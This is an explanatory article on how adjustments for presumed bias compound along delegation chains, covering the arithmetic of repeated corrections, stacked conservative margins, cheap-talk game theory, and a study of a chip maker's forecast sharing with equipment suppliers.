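# Compounding corrections in delegation chains: when each link adjusts for the bias it presumes in the next

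## What compounding corrections are

Compounding corrections are adjustments that pile up as information passes from one person to the next, because each recipient changes it to offset a bias they expect from the person before. Take an engineer who honestly estimates that a job needs 100 hours. The estimate goes through three reviewers, who each cut the figure they receive by 20% because they believe that people pad their estimates. The first passes on 80 hours, the second 64 and the third 51.2. Whoever sets the budget then allows about half the time the job needs, although nobody lied and each cut looks prudent.

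A *delegation chain* is a sequence of people or AI agents, called *links*, in which each passes reports, orders or instructions to the next. The engineer and the reviewers are four links. A *presumed bias* is the distortion a link believes its neighbour adds, whether or not the neighbour does. A *correction* is a change a link makes to what it receives or sends in order to offset a presumed bias. The *correction factor* is the number by which the link multiplies the value it received, so a 20% cut is a factor of 0.8. *Compounding* is the multiplication of these factors along the chain, here 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

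A correction factor implies a fairly exact belief about the bias. A reviewer who cuts an estimate by 20% is acting as if the honest figure were four-fifths of the estimate, which means someone inflated the honest figure by 25%. Most reviewers probably wouldn't describe their cut this way, and may never have checked whether 25% is about right.

Senders also make corrections. An engineer who expects a 20% cut can submit 125 hours so that 100 remain, and if engineer and reviewer keep responding to each other in this way, the corrections can grow without limit in a runaway. The same can happen to instructions going down a chain. A director who needs a report on Friday and expects staff to run late asks for it on Wednesday, and the manager below, with the same expectation, asks for it on Monday. In supply chains, the value passed along is an order for goods, and mutual correction is one of several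 candidate explanations for the bullwhip effect, in which orders become more variable from the shop back towards the factory.

### When a correction helps and when it does harm

Suppose the engineer really does pad, and submits 125 hours for a 100-hour job. One reviewer who cuts 20% restores the true figure, and the chain is more accurate than one in which everybody passes numbers along untouched. The general case for correction rests on the fact that people do distort what they send upwards. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, used internal communications between a monitoring agency and upper-level officials in China to study how officials distort the reporting of citizens' online complaints. A superior who took such reports at face value would be making a mistake. (Multiplication would not be much help there, though. A superior can scale down an inflated number, but no factor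 brings back a complaint that somebody left out.)

People also correct too little. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which receivers tended to trust a message too much, even when they knew the sender had a reason to slant it. A rule against all adjustment would therefore replace overcorrection with undercorrection.

The table follows a job that truly needs 100 hours past three reviewers, each of whom cuts 20%. Only the engineer's padding varies.

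| Engineer's padding | Submitted | After one reviewer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51.2 |
| 10% | 110 | 88 | 70.4 | 56.3 |
| 25% | 125 | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| 95% | 195.3 | 156.3 | 125 | 100 |

The first three rows each show a different way correction can go wrong. If there is no bias, even the first cut makes the estimate less accurate. If the bias is smaller than the reviewer presumes, the correction overshoots. With padding of 10%, a single 20% cut turns an estimate 10 hours too high into one 12 hours too low. A 20% cut brings the figure closer to the truth only when the padding exceeds about 11%. If another link has already removed the bias, correcting for it again introduces a new error. With padding of 25%, the first reviewer's cut gives the correct figure of 100 hours, and the other two reviewers then cut it further to remove padding that is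 no longer there.

That last failure is the one specific to chains, and it can happen even when no one holds a false belief about engineers. The second reviewer may be right that engineers pad by 25%, but can't tell that the first reviewer has already corrected for it, because a figure of 100 looks the same whether it came straight from an engineer or from a reviewer who had cut it.

Three cuts can also give the right answer. This happens if the engineer nearly doubles the estimate, as in the last row, or if the engineer pads by 25% and the first two reviewers each remove the padding added by the person below them, then add 25% of their own. A chain overcorrects only when it removes more distortion than it adds, and the number of corrections alone is not enough to determine that.

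A link sometimes misjudges its neighbour because doing so is convenient. *Individual and Organizational Forces Influencing the Interpretation of Indicators* (Webb, 1969) reviews how officials interpret military and political evidence. Eugene Webb wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body, and it lists ways in which people dismiss news that clashes with what they already think. One way is to discount the source. Webb imagines a harassed official who receives a report of trouble in a calm region and responds, "Joe is always spooked by shadows under the bed." Joe may have that bias, but the official assumes it because the news is unwelcome, which is a poor basis for deciding how much to discount Joe's report.

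Experience may not correct such misjudgements. *Learning Source Biases* (2023) models a manager who observes signals from several sources over a long period and is mistaken about the biases of the familiar ones. The manager's prediction of the truth stays distorted in the long run, and the size of the distortion depends only on the misjudged sources, not on the unfamiliar ones. The model is theoretical and has many sources reporting to one person rather than a chain, so it can't establish how often real managers stay mistaken in this way. It does show that more data need not correct the predictions of someone who starts with a wrong view of who is biased and by how much.

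### Two things that look similar

Research on organisations tends to call any change to a message "distortion". Fulk and Mani, in *Distortion of Communication in Hierarchical Relationships*, define the term as modifying messages on their way to receivers. By that definition a correction is a distortion, whatever its purpose, so a finding that messages change on their way up a hierarchy does not by itself show that anyone was correcting for a bias.

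Messages can change along a chain without any link offsetting a bias it presumes in another. Much of the change is loss of detail. An essay on Econlib, an economics website, describes a marketing vice-president who asks a manager for advice, and the manager asks a team of experts. The team condenses its opinion for the manager, who condenses it again for the vice-president, and qualifications drop out at each step. The essay's author once described a Massachusetts snowstorm to students in Louisiana as a "hurricane with snow". That works as a metaphor when both people know it is one, but a listener who takes it literally and repeats it passes on a falsehood. The economist Gordon Tullock called the general phenomenon "whispering down the lane" and held, according to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Links may also withhold information.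 *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) predicts that middle managers pass less information upwards the more superiors they have above them.

Signal loss along a chain can follow the same arithmetic as compounding corrections, so the two are easy to confuse. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyses a chain of AI agents that only relay a message. One agent starts with a vote that leans towards one of two answers by an amount μ₀, and each step has a reliability γ, which is below 1 when the step is lossy. The paper calls this lean "bias", but it means the signal itself, not a distortion of it. After L steps, the remaining lean is γ^L × μ₀. If γ is 0.8 and L is 3, 51.2% of the signal survives, the same fraction as in the engineer's estimate.

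However, a vote that has lost half its lean is closer to a coin toss and gives the receiver less information, while the engineer's estimate arrives as 51.2 hours, as precise as the original but predictably too low. The remedies also differ. Anyone who knows the three correction factors can divide them out and recover 100, but nobody can reconstruct a caveat from a summary that omits it. For a chain that only relays, the paper recommends that the intermediate steps bring in new evidence, for instance by looking something up or verifying a claim.

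The other lookalike is a chain whose links agree with an error and strengthen it. Suppose the three reviewers have no opinion about padding, but each cuts the estimate by 20% because they think the director would like a low number. The result is again 51.2 hours. Webb puts distortion to please the receiver first in the list of biases that organisations produce, and thinks it does most harm when the subordinate guesses wrong and the superior wanted a straight account. Webb thinks wrong guesses are more likely in rigid hierarchies where people at different levels meet rarely and formally.

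Correcting and pleasing both rest on a guess about a neighbour. A link that corrects adjusts the message to offset an error it thinks is there, while a link that pleases moves the message towards what it thinks the receiver wants to hear. An observer who sees only the numbers cannot tell which is happening, but changing what the reviewers know might reveal it. If they learn that an outside auditor has already confirmed the 100 hours, a reviewer who was correcting for padding no longer has a reason to cut the figure, but one who was pleasing the director still does.

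Agreement among equals can also strengthen an error. Webb calls this "pseudo-confirmation". Colleagues discuss a matter before each signs a report, and the receiver mistakes their signatures for independent judgements. Webb's example is the country team, in which American agencies in a foreign country agree on one interpretation to send home. The suggested safeguard is to let a dissenter attach a minority opinion. Here too, the final message is more wrong, or at least more confident, than its parts justified, and again nobody has corrected for anything.

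### Origins in the study of bureaucracy

The idea that errors build up level by level goes back at least to the economics of bureaucracy in the 1960s. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) assumes that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time, and concludes that they distort the information they send up and the orders they send down. Downs adds that in many ordinary situations these errors are "cumulative rather than self-correcting" as a hierarchy gains levels. Officials at the top of a tall hierarchy may end up with an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions, while those at the bottom may spend much of their time on work unrelated to the goals of those at the top.

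Downs offers these as hypotheses, "denuded of all explanatory material" to fit a word limit, and the paper has no data on how fast distortion grows. He expanded on them in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), a book meant to give analysts a theory that could predict at least some of what bureaus do.

In the 1964 paper, Downs describes officials at each level who distort messages to suit themselves or their bureau. If they all distort in the same direction, the errors add up, but this accumulation is also not yet compounding correction. Wary superiors could in principle make the chain self-correcting if each removed the distortion added by the level below, but they could also overcorrect. The paper doesn't discuss superiors who discount what they hear, so it supports the claim that there is often something to correct but doesn't show what happens when people try to correct it.

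Five years later, Webb does describe good administrators as suspicious of their aides' reports, because they know that well-meaning aides shape them. The administrators Webb admires respond by asking someone else rather than by discounting the reports. At Los Alamos, where American scientists were building the atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr sought out the 25-year-old Richard Feynman to test a new idea before taking it to the senior people, because Feynman argued while the others were too polite. Downs similarly recommends duplicate channels of information, which look wasteful but which those at the top need in order to check how much the official channel distorts what they hear.

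Unlike cutting an estimate by 20%, asking Feynman brings new evidence into the chain. A busy reviewer would presumably prefer the cut because it is quick and easy, but it is only as good as the reviewer's guess about the person below. If the model in *Learning Source Biases* is a fair guide, a second channel doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a superior who stays mistaken about the old sources can still be wrong after new ones arrive. Neither Downs nor Webb measured how much superiors discount information, or whether they discount information that someone else has already discounted.

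The question has come up again because developers now build chains of LLM agents, which are large language models that make decisions or take actions in a given role. Each agent's output becomes the next one's input, and people may sit at any point in the chain. Such a chain can repeat the same adjustment many times before a person looks at the result. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* notes that researchers still disagree about whether language models reproduce, amplify or weaken human biases in communication, so it is not obvious whether agents will discount one another as wary managers do.

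## Calculating when corrections cancel, pile up or run away

Fixed corrections multiply, so their combined effect is easy to calculate. When two links keep changing their corrections in response to each other, the corrections may settle down or grow without limit, depending on how strongly each link reacts.

### Fixed corrections

Let T be the true value that enters a chain of n links. Each link can add a bias of its own, which multiplies the value by β, and can make a correction, which multiplies it by the correction factor c. An honest link has β = 1, and a link that corrects nothing has c = 1. The value F that comes out at the end is

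F = T × (β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)

The corrections cancel the biases when the two brackets multiply to 1, or equivalently, when the logs of all the β's and c's add up to zero. The order of the links makes no difference. Presumed biases don't appear in the formula because a link's belief about its neighbour affects the result only through the factor the link chooses.

The table shows F ÷ T for a chain of honest links that all make the same correction.

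| Number of links | Each cuts 20% | Each adds 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.05 |

A link that adds 25% undoes one that cuts 20%, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so a chain with four links that cut 20% and one that adds 25% gives the same result as a chain with three that cut 20%. A cut and a rise of the same percentage do not cancel. A 20% cut followed by a 20% rise leaves 0.96 of the true value, and five such pairs in a row leave the result more than 18% too low.

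When an engineer pads an estimate by 25% and two reviewers each cut it by 20%, it ends up 20% too low. As a ratio, that error is as large as the original 25% overestimate. Corrections that oppose a bias bring the value closer to the truth, measured as a ratio, only if their logs add up to less than twice the log of the bias, ignoring signs. Three reviewers who knew about one another could remove the 25% padding by cutting about 7.2% each.

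Links can also aim for the right factor and miss. Each of five links may miss by 0.1 in logs, or roughly 10%. If the misses are independent, they partly offset each other, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of links, which gives an error of about 25% here. If all five links miss by that amount in the same direction, the error is 65%. A chain whose links all learned the same rule of thumb about their neighbours is probably closer to the 65% case.

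The formula covers only corrections that multiply. Corrections that add or subtract fixed amounts are summed instead, and the order matters in a chain that mixes the two kinds. Starting from 100, subtracting 10 and then cutting 20% gives 72, but cutting 20% first and then subtracting 10 gives 70.

### Stacked margins

People also adjust numbers because they are unsure, without suspecting anybody of bias. Suppose the cost of a project is the number of units times the hours per unit times the cost per hour, and a different specialist estimates each. To be safe, each specialist reports a figure with only a 5% chance of being too low. The director multiplies the three figures and assumes the product also has a 5% chance of being too low, but the true chance is about 0.2%.

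To see why, assume the three quantities are independent and lognormal, meaning their logs follow the normal bell curve. Assume also that they are equally uncertain, so all three logs have the same standard deviation, σ.

1. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so each specialist's figure is 1.645σ too high in logs, compared with the median.
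2. Multiplying the figures adds their logs, which puts the product 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above its median.
3. The variances of independent quantities add, so the log of the true product has a variance of 3σ² and a standard deviation of √3 × σ = 1.732σ.
4. The director's figure is therefore 4.935 ÷ 1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, which is the 99.8th percentile.

The percentile the product reaches doesn't depend on σ. For n equally uncertain factors the last step gives 1.645 × √n, so the product reaches its 99th percentile with two factors and its 99.99th with five. If the director wants the product at its 95th percentile, the three specialists should each report their 83rd. The size of the unnecessary margin does depend on σ. With σ = 0.5, each specialist's 95th-percentile figure is 2.3 times the median, and the director ends up with 2.8 times the product's real 95th percentile.

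*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes how setting several independent inputs to a multiplicative model at some upper percentile puts the result at a higher percentile than any of the inputs. Bogen also calls this "creeping safety".

Whether corrections pile up in real organisations has been disputed in environmental regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs Superfund, a programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. Its stated goal was that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above the target. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, EPA's guidance combined cautious assumptions in a way that required far more clean-up than was needed to meet that goal.

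EPA (2004) replied to this kind of criticism in a staff paper, *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*. Some critics had implied that combining two 95th-percentile assumptions gives a result above the 99th percentile, and that combining three gives one above the 99.9th. (The second figure is slightly too high even for the equally uncertain factors above.) EPA accepted this reasoning for inputs that vary equally and have distributions of the same shape, but said that such inputs are rare. The concentration of a chemical may vary a thousandfold across a site, while the amount of air people breathe varies by perhaps 25%. The result then depends almost entirely on the concentration, and a cautious assumption about breathing hardly changes it.

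The calculation above can be adapted to check this by letting the uncertainties differ. The number of standard deviations is then 1.645 × (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²). If σ₁ is ten times as large as each of the others, three 95th percentiles give a product at about its 97.5th percentile, a much milder excess. If the assessor takes the median of the most variable factor and the 95th percentile of the other two, the product is only at its 63rd percentile. So EPA is right that nobody can tell how cautious an estimate is by counting its cautious assumptions. But EPA concedes that without a detailed uncertainty analysis it can't say where in the plausible range its own estimates fall.

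A 95th percentile can also be lower than the mean. EPA gives the example of 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1, and the mean is 19.47 (EPA's paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 1.947). The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, which one member of a divided committee wrote for those who favoured caution, uses this possibility against the critics. If the 95th percentile of every factor is below its mean, multiplying more of them makes the result less cautious relative to the mean.

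That is correct, but for lognormal factors it requires σ to exceed 3.29, where the 95th percentile is more than 200 times the median. Scientists may be that uncertain about the potency of a little-studied chemical, but few people who estimate project costs are. With σ = 0.5, each factor's 95th percentile is twice its mean, so the product of three 95th percentiles is eight times the product of the three means.

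The National Academies' appendix has a better argument for caution itself, which is that one kind of error is often worse than the other. A traveller going to an airport would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late, so it makes sense to allow extra time. This justifies one margin, but if the traveller's assistant and the taxi company each add their own for the same traffic, the traveller will wait a long time at the gate. Neither the assistant nor the company knows how bad missing the flight would be.

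Stacked margins differ from corrections for presumed bias, although a single number can contain both. A specialist who adds 25% because the quantity is uncertain is adding a margin, while one who adds 25% because the person below is always too optimistic is making a correction. The product formula applies directly to the correction.

### Two links that respond to each other

So far, each link has chosen its factor once. In repeated dealings, the sender learns how much the receiver discounts and the receiver learns how much the sender inflates, as buyers and suppliers do when they exchange forecasts. A simple model shows when their adjustments settle.

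Let x be the natural log of the sender's inflation, so that the sender reports the truth times eˣ. Let y be the log of the receiver's discount, so that the receiver divides the report by eʸ. After each round, both sides adjust:

next x = a·y + u

next y = b·x + u

Here a is the share of the receiver's latest discount that the sender offsets. With a = 1 the sender offsets all of it, and with a above 1 the sender overreacts. Similarly, b measures how strongly the receiver responds to inflation. Each side also adds a small positive amount u every time, the sender perhaps to gain something and the receiver perhaps out of general suspicion. The model is only an illustration, and real people may react less regularly.

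Substituting the second equation into the first gives the sender's inflation two rounds later:

x after two rounds = a·(b·x + u) + u = a·b·x + (1 + a)·u

Every two rounds, then, the old inflation x is multiplied by a·b and a constant is added. If a·b is below 1, the effect of the old inflation fades and x approaches the value that this step leaves unchanged, x = (1 + a)·u ÷ (1 − a·b). The receiver's discount approaches y = (1 + b)·u ÷ (1 − a·b). If a·b equals 1, x rises by the same amount every two rounds, without limit. If a·b is above 1, the rise accelerates.

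The next table shows the factor by which the sender inflates the truth when u = 0.05 (a push of about 5%) and both sides start out honest.

| Round | a = b = 0.8 | a = b = 1.0 | a = b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.65 | 3.66 |
| 20 | 1.28 | 2.72 | about 11,300 |
| Long run | 1.28 | no limit | no limit |

The middle column is the worrying one because neither side does anything that looks unreasonable. Each offsets exactly what the other did last time and adds 5% to be safe, which is enough to make the corrections run away, though slowly. For the numbers to settle, at least one side has to leave part of the other's adjustment uncorrected.

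Restraint on one side may be enough, since stability depends only on the product of a and b. If the sender has a = 1.2 and the receiver has b = 0.7, the product is 0.84 and the corrections settle, with the sender inflating by a factor of 1.99 and the receiver dividing by 1.70. The receiver's decision is still 17% too high. Removing u also helps. If both sides start honest and neither adds anything extra, x and y stay at zero whatever a and b are, but when a·b is above 1, any small disturbance will start the growth.

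The decision can be exactly right even when the reported numbers run away. The receiver acts on the truth times eˣ⁻ʸ. If a = b and both sides start honest, x and y are equal in every round, so the receiver acts on the true value. In round ten of the last column, for example, a true value of 100 appears in the report as 366, and the receiver divides by 3.66 and acts on 100.

A runaway makes the arrangement between the two sides fragile, even if they understand each other well. The report misleads anyone who reads it without applying the discount, such as an auditor, another department, or a forecasting program trained on old reports. The discount also hurts an honest newcomer, whose report of 100 the receiver treats as 27. The decision stays right only as long as the receiver keeps up. In round ten, a receiver who is one round behind makes a decision 29% too high when a = b = 1.2, compared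 with 0.7% too high when both are 0.8.

### The objection from game theory

An economist might object that sensible people would avoid this situation, because a receiver who knows how biased the sender is can undo the bias exactly, leaving nothing to compound.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the model behind much of the later work on this. A sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that it costs nothing to send and only matters through what the receiver infers from it. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. Signals are more informative, in a sense the paper makes precise, when the two sides want more similar things. (Kono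 and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

*Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) gives a numerical example, restated here in days. A job may take anything from 0 to 100 days, with every length equally likely, and the contractor always wants the client to budget 10 days more than the job will take. In equilibrium, the contractor says only whether the job will take less or more than 30 days, and the client budgets 15 days or 65. A contractor with a 30-day job would like a budget of 40 days, which is halfway between the two, and so has no preference. With a shorter job the contractor prefers the 15-day budget, and with a longer one the 65-day budget, so the client can believe the message.

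The client's budgets average 50 days, and so do the jobs. The contractor therefore gains nothing on average from the bias, but the client learns very little. Exact quotes would not work here, because if the client took 10 days off every quote, the contractor would add 20, and the client would then have to take off 20. The middle column of the table shows the same race, except that there the two sides multiply instead of adding and subtracting days. Game theorists rule out the runaway by assuming that both sides foresee it, so the contractor sends only a vague message.

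### Why reports stay inflated

Cheap talk can't easily explain why real reports are inflated, because in such a model words mean whatever the two sides expect them to mean. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add readers who take a report literally, as some investors do with analysts' recommendations. Suppose that a share s of the readers is naive and the rest know how the sender behaves. The sender wants the average reader to act on a figure that exceeds the truth by an amount B. Since the informed readers work out the truth, the naive readers have to supply the whole excess:

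s × (truth + inflation) + (1 − s) × truth = truth + B

This simplifies to inflation = B ÷ s. If B is 10 days and half the readers are naive, the sender adds 20 days. The sender adds 100 days if one reader in ten is naive, and 1,000 if one in a hundred is. The rarer naive readers are, the more the report misleads each of them. Informed readers subtract the right amount and lose nothing. As in the runaway model, naive readers are the ones harmed when the numbers grow, even though here the sender and the informed readers are already in equilibrium.

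The same formula holds when there is a single reader, who is naive with probability s. In a footnote, Kartik and colleagues add that the reader need not be naive, as long as the sender thinks they might be. Inflation can therefore continue even in a chain where everybody sees through it.

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, find that when the receiver may be naive, the sender exaggerates and the resulting action is biased, but the message carries more precise information than it would if the receiver were certain to be strategic. A sender who might be taken literally has reason not to exaggerate too far, which makes the amount of exaggeration predictable.

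A cost of lying has a similar effect. In an example by Kartik and colleagues, the cost is k times the square of the exaggeration. For large true values the exaggeration approaches B ÷ k, so doubling k halves that limit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies such costs on a scale with a maximum, and lists audits, the effort of falsifying records and a dislike of lying among their sources. Almost every sender still exaggerates, because the receiver expects it and would infer too low a value from an honest report, as happens to the honest newcomer in the runaway model. But senders near the top of the scale have no room to exaggerate, so several of them send the same message and the receiver can't tell them apart.

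Real runaways can end this way. A budget limit or a five-point scale stops the numbers from growing by making the highest reports uninformative. The earlier examples of inflation by B ÷ s depend on a scale with no upper limit.

### Longer chains of strategic links

Most of these models have one sender and no intermediaries. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) study messages that must pass through a chain of intermediaries, each of whom may want to influence the final decision. When no player randomises between messages, the order of the intermediaries doesn't matter, and adding them cannot improve the information that gets through. Neither result holds when players randomise.

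The contractor example can also show how information gets lost. The supplementary appendix adds two go-betweens who each want a budget 80 days above the truth. A go-between who hears that the job is short expects it to take 15 days and wants a budget of 95, so he prefers to tell the client that the job is long. The client would then hear "long" whatever the contractor said, and would have no reason to believe it. One such go-between is enough to remove all the information from the message, so the second makes no difference. In the product formula, by contrast, every additional link with a factor other than 1 changes the result.

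If the contractor can instead tell both go-betweens, and each reports separately to the client, the message can reach the client intact. The client can respond to contradictory reports by assuming that the job takes no time at all, which neither go-between wants. Downs argued for duplicate channels as a check on the official one. In this example, the threat of a contradiction may also keep both go-betweens honest. This works only because they hear the same thing, since with noisy information even honest reports would sometimes disagree.

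Passing information along a line can also help. *Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) considers a manager with two experts who each observe a noisy signal of 0 or 1 about an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. Both experts want the manager to act on a figure that exceeds the truth by the same known amount. An expert who sees a 0 can shift the manager's action upwards by reporting a 1, and is willing to do so if the bias is more than half the shift. When a single expert reports, this lie moves the action from 1/3 to 2/3, so the expert is honest with a bias of up to 1/6.

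If the first expert instead reports to the second, who tells the manager only whether both signals were 0 or at least one was 1, the manager's action is 1/4 when both were 0 and 5/8 otherwise. A lie would now shift the action further past what the experts want than it would with direct reports, so they stay honest with a bias of up to 3/16. For biases between 1/6 and 3/16, the chain passes on information that direct reports can't. This is consistent with the result about go-betweens, because they have no information of their own, while Migrow's second expert has a signal to combine with the first expert's.

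### What both sides need to know

The objection from game theory is right about a receiver who knows the sender's bias, but the models assume much more than that. In Migrow's example, every part of the model is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Kartik makes the same assumption about everything except the truth that the sender observes. Ambrus and colleagues acknowledge that perfect knowledge of other people's biases may be unrealistic. They show with an example that one of their equilibria with randomisation closely resembles the outcome under slight uncertainty about a go-between's bias. Slight uncertainty therefore need not ruin the analysis, but a manager who has never checked how much people pad is more than slightly uncertain.

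As in the runaway, heavy inflation turns a receiver's small misunderstanding into a large error. If a contractor wants 10 extra days and thinks there is a 10% chance that the client takes quotes literally, the contractor adds 100 days. A client who understands the strategy but thinks the contractor assumed 20% takes off only 50 days, and budgets 50 too many. If the two percentages were 50% and 60%, the client would be wrong by about three days.

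A receiver who doesn't know the size of a sender's bias can at best be right on average. *On the Combination of Biased Members* (Shimizu, 2023) assumes that a boss knows which way a subordinate leans but not how strongly. The truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the simplest case the bias of a subordinate who leans upwards is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the truth is 0, subordinates with a bias below 0.29 admit it and the others report 1. The boss therefore treats a report of 1 as 0.59. This is the best available correction, but it is too low when the report is true and too high when it is false.

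The best design for a chain can also depend on whether the boss knows how biased the advisers are. Shimizu describes an earlier model by Krishna and Morgan in which the boss knows the exact biases and generally does better with two advisers who lean in opposite directions. When the sizes of the biases are private, Shimizu finds that two advisers who lean the same way are better. In the simplest case, the boss's expected loss is 0.148 with two similar advisers and 0.188 with two opposed ones, compared with 0.25 for a boss who hears nothing. Someone who pairs reviewers as if their biases were known could therefore choose the worse pair.

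*Learning Source Biases* showed that experience does not necessarily supply the missing knowledge. In a delegation chain, the receiver also needs to know what the links in between have already corrected. In the game-theoretic models the receiver has this knowledge, because in equilibrium everyone correctly anticipates everyone else's strategy. Three reviewers with that knowledge would cut a total of 20% between them to remove padding of 25%.

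## Recognising mutual correction in people's estimates and forecasts

Many managers believe that forecasts are too optimistic and that evaluators adjust for this. Rasmusen (1992) cites a 1987 survey in which Pruitt and Gitman asked financial officers at Fortune 500 companies about the revenue forecasts in investment proposals. Eighty percent thought the forecasts were too high, and they blamed inexperience about as often as intent. When asked whether evaluators consider forecasts optimistic and adjust them, 59% agreed and 20% disagreed.

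These are opinions, so they don't show how much evaluators really cut, or whether the forecasters had already allowed for the cut. Evidence of mutual correction has to show each side changing its behaviour over time in response to the other.

Asking forecasters whether they pad may not help much, because people can slant a number without meaning to. Cyert, March and Starbuck (1961) studied this possibility in the laboratory in *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation*. Their first experiment tested whether people estimate costs and sales as if they faced a biased pay-off, where an error in one direction hurts them more than an error in the other. The second used explicit pay-offs, some biased and some not, to study estimation within an organisation. A cost estimator who expects more trouble over an overrun than over unspent money might estimate high without meaning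 to, and sincerely deny padding.

### A chip maker and its suppliers

The most direct field evidence comes from the trade in machines for making computer chips. Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, followed one very large chip maker and 78 of its equipment suppliers from September 1999 to July 2001. The chip maker told suppliers two years or more ahead which machines it planned to buy. It could reschedule or cancel these non-binding "soft orders", and it usually placed a firm order only three to six months before it wanted the machine. Building the machine took longer than that, so a supplier who wanted to deliver on time had to start while the order was still soft.

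Both the chip maker and its supplier had reasons for distrust. A one-hour delay in installing new capacity could cost a chip maker more than $100,000, so it was tempting to order too many machines and cancel some later. A supplier who trusted every soft order could be left with a customised machine that nobody wanted, and the average machine was priced at about $1.4 million. The study covers 3,031 orders in all. The chip maker turned 53.2% of the soft orders into firm orders and cancelled the rest.

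Terwiesch and colleagues tested five hypotheses. Four concern the suppliers, who should take longer over an order if the chip maker

- has often changed the delivery date of that order,
- has often changed the dates of other recent orders, or
- has recently cancelled many soft orders, especially (the fourth hypothesis) when the industry is booming.

The fifth is that the chip maker cancels more orders with suppliers who have delivered late.

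The statistical model has two parts. One estimates the probability that the chip maker cancels a soft order. The other, a duration analysis, estimates the rate at which suppliers deliver outstanding orders, where a lower rate means a longer wait. Duration analysis can include orders that were still undelivered when the study ended, which an ordinary regression on delivery times would have to leave out. The model also controls for the machine's price and technology, the delivery time the chip maker asked for, and congestion at the supplier's factory.

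The results support all five hypotheses. The table gives the main effects. The two rows on cancellations and the last row are recalculated from the paper's estimates.

| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| The chip maker moves an order's date by one month | Delivery takes 0.25 months longer |
| The average date change on recent orders rises by one month | Delivery takes 0.16 months longer |
| Recent cancellations rise from 0% to 45%, in a downturn | Delivery takes 6.5 days longer |
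| Recent cancellations rise from 0% to 45%, in an upturn | Delivery takes 72 days longer |
| The supplier's past deliveries were later by one unit of time | The odds of cancellation rise by 21% |

Two of the paper's summaries are easy to misread. It says that each extra percentage point of cancellations adds 1.59 days to delivery, but that is the average for an upturn, and the same figures give only 0.14 days in a downturn. It also says that a week of past lateness makes cancellation 19 percentage points more likely, but this treats a coefficient of 0.190 as a change in probability, when in this kind of model it is a change in the log of the odds. Starting from the average cancellation rate of 46.8%, the increase is just under five points. The unit isn't entirely clear, since the paper interprets the coefficient per week but gives the variable's average in months.

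Only some of this is evidence of correction for a presumed bias. A supplier who waits because the delivery date keeps moving may want better information, and would have the same reason to wait if the forecasts were honest. Delays that follow cancellations are better evidence of correction, because repeated cancellations suggest that the chip maker orders more than it needs.

Even there, the motive is uncertain. Terwiesch and colleagues describe the two sides as playing tit for tat, each punishing the other for past behaviour. But a supplier who doubts that a soft order is real would also start late, with no wish to punish anyone. The larger effect in an upturn fits either account, since a supplier with plenty of other customers loses more by working on an order that disappears, and also risks less by retaliating. The motive matters to anyone trying to repair the relationship, because proof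 that the chip maker needs a machine should persuade a doubtful supplier to start, but perhaps not an angry one.

The evidence about the chip maker is weaker because the study uses cancellations to measure forecast inflation. A late supplier may lose an order because the chip maker no longer needs the machine, even if the original forecast was honest. Some machines may also be hard to build and uncertain in demand, which would make them late and often cancelled. The model controls for several features of the machines, but it can't rule out this explanation.

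It is also unclear whether the two responses are strong enough for the corrections to keep growing. In the two-link model, that depends on the product of the responses. In an upturn, one more point of cancellations delays delivery by 1.59 days. If all of that delay counts as lateness and lateness is measured in weeks, the delay leads to about 1.1 further points of cancellations, slightly more than the original increase. If lateness is measured in months, the delay leads to only 0.25 points, and the effect dies out. In a downturn, the effect dies out with either unit.

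Because the study covered a single buyer, all 78 suppliers received forecasts through the same system, so differences between systems can't explain why some were slower than others. But this buyer was unusually powerful, and it bought each type of machine from only one supplier. A buyer with alternatives might drop a late supplier instead of sending it inflated forecasts, and suppliers might trust a smaller customer's soft orders even less. Terwiesch and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to other industries. The chip maker redesigned its forecasts in response to the findings and began to give suppliers ranges instead of single figures.

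### How cautious one supplier was

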